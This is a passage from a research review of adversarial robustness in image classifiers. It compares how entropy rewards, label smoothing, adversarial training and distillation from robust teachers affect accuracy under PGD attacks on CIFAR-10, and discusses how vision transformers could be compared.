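| Attack | Ordinary (%) | Entropy reward (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Adversarial training and entropy reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
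| None | 94.78 | 94.71 | 95.15 | 86.47 | 87.87 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 0 | 37.49 | 46.12 | 48.87 | 53.89 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | 0 | 5.01 | 6.26 | 43.03 | 45.95 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 10.26 | 19.56 |
| Transferred images, 10 steps, 8/255 | 7.57 | 13.26 | 10.20 | 63.90 | 65.82 |

The network trained with the entropy reward seems fairly robust after ten steps of PGD, with 37.49% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 5.01% after forty steps. Transferred images also lower accuracy much more than the ten-step attack does, to 13.26%. Random search with 10,000 tries found adversarial images for about 6% of the CIFAR-10 images on which the gradient attack had failed, compared with 15% for the label-smoothed network and zero for the adversarially trained ones.

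Jin and colleagues also examined why the gradient attack struggles. They divided the correct logit's lead by the norm of the logits' gradient, much like the distance formula for linear classifiers. They then measured how much the actual change in the logits under attack differed from the linear prediction, relative to the size of that prediction.

| Network | Lead divided by gradient norm | Departure from linearity | Accuracy under a Euclidean attack (%) |
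|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Entropy reward | 2.81 | 52.5 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial training and entropy reward | 2.99 | 5.4 | 61.4 |

The linear formula gives almost the same distance to the boundary for the two networks trained with the entropy reward, but one keeps 61.4% accuracy and the other 16.6%. The formula fails for the second network because its outputs are flat close to each image but steep a little further away, so its logits change about fifty times more than their gradient predicts.

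The entropy reward helped when combined with adversarial training. The gain under 40-step PGD was 2.9 points at 8/255 and 9.3 points at 16/255. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, the gains were 0.9 and 7.1 points respectively. The small gain at 8/255 is therefore partly specific to the attack, and TRADES did slightly better there without an entropy reward. At 16/255, the gain was still about 7 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker also used smoothed labels to counter the defence. The experiments predate the routine use of AutoAttack, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

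Entropy therefore seems to help as a regulariser that changes what adversarial training learns, but offers little protection by itself. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' result for label smoothing from the same year.

### Robust teachers with low and high entropy

Newer robust networks show that robustness doesn't require high entropy either. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used robust networks from the leaderboard as teachers for a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At each step, PGD alters an image to attack the student, which then learns to reproduce the teacher's output for that image. They measured the entropy of the teachers' outputs on the attacked images.

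| Teacher | Entropy on images that attack the student | Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Student's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | low | 73.71 | 44.07 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | broad, higher | 64.20 | 50.94 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | low | 63.38 | 41.08 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | broad, higher | 56.94 | 52.21 |

The most robust teacher has low entropy and the least robust has high entropy, but the two in the middle are nearly equally robust despite differing in entropy. The WideResNet-28-10 is the same network as C3 in Ledda and colleagues' experiment, where it was also among the networks with low entropy on clean inputs.

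The perturbations target the student, and many of them barely affect a strong teacher, so a low value here does not mean that the teacher's output stays near-one-hot under a direct attack. Lee and Chung call a perturbation transferable if it moves the teacher's output closer to its output under a direct attack than to its clean output. For the two teachers with low entropy, only 15% and 20% of the perturbations were transferable, compared with 68% and 98% for the other two. Lee and Chung also used training images, on which a teacher is likely to be more confident than on new ones.

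The students show the opposite pattern from their teachers. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached a robust accuracy of 46.46%, higher than the student of the most robust teacher available. Students of the low-entropy teachers improved on attacked training images but lost accuracy on attacked test images late in training.

Lee and Chung changed the entropy of the targets directly by mixing increasing amounts of the one-hot label into the outputs of the teacher, a WideResNet-70-16. As the targets became sharper, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more about attacked images and overfitted more. Because the teacher stayed the same, this is good evidence that the sharpness of the targets causes part of the problem.

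Weighting each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output for it raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34% and 50.35% with the two low-entropy teachers, compared with at most 44.94% for six earlier distillation methods. High-entropy images carry more useful information about attacks. With one low-entropy teacher, a student trained on only the 4,839 images with transferable perturbations reached 44.00%, close to the 44.42% reached with all 50,000.

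These results and those of Jin and colleagues both show that soft targets can make adversarial training more effective. Neither set of results supports the idea that diffuse outputs themselves make a network more robust. All the networks in both studies are convolutional.

### One transformer trained both ways

The most direct evidence for vision transformers would come from training one architecture with and without adversarial images, then measuring entropy, signed calibration error and span on both versions. *RobustART* (2021) trained a suitable pair and compared their robustness: an ordinary ViT-B/16 and one trained under the same settings using "half adversarial training". Training the same model only on attacked images did not converge. Running the clean test images through such a pair would show how much adversarial training changes a transformer's entropy.

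Published checkpoints are a riskier choice, because robust transformers often need a different training recipe. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that adversarially training XCiT-S with the strong augmentation usual for transformers, including mixup and CutMix, gave very poor robust accuracy. Leaving out mixup and CutMix for the robust version also removes their soft targets, which should lower its entropy, while adversarial training tends to raise it. The robust and standard versions could then have similar entropy even if each change had a large effect.
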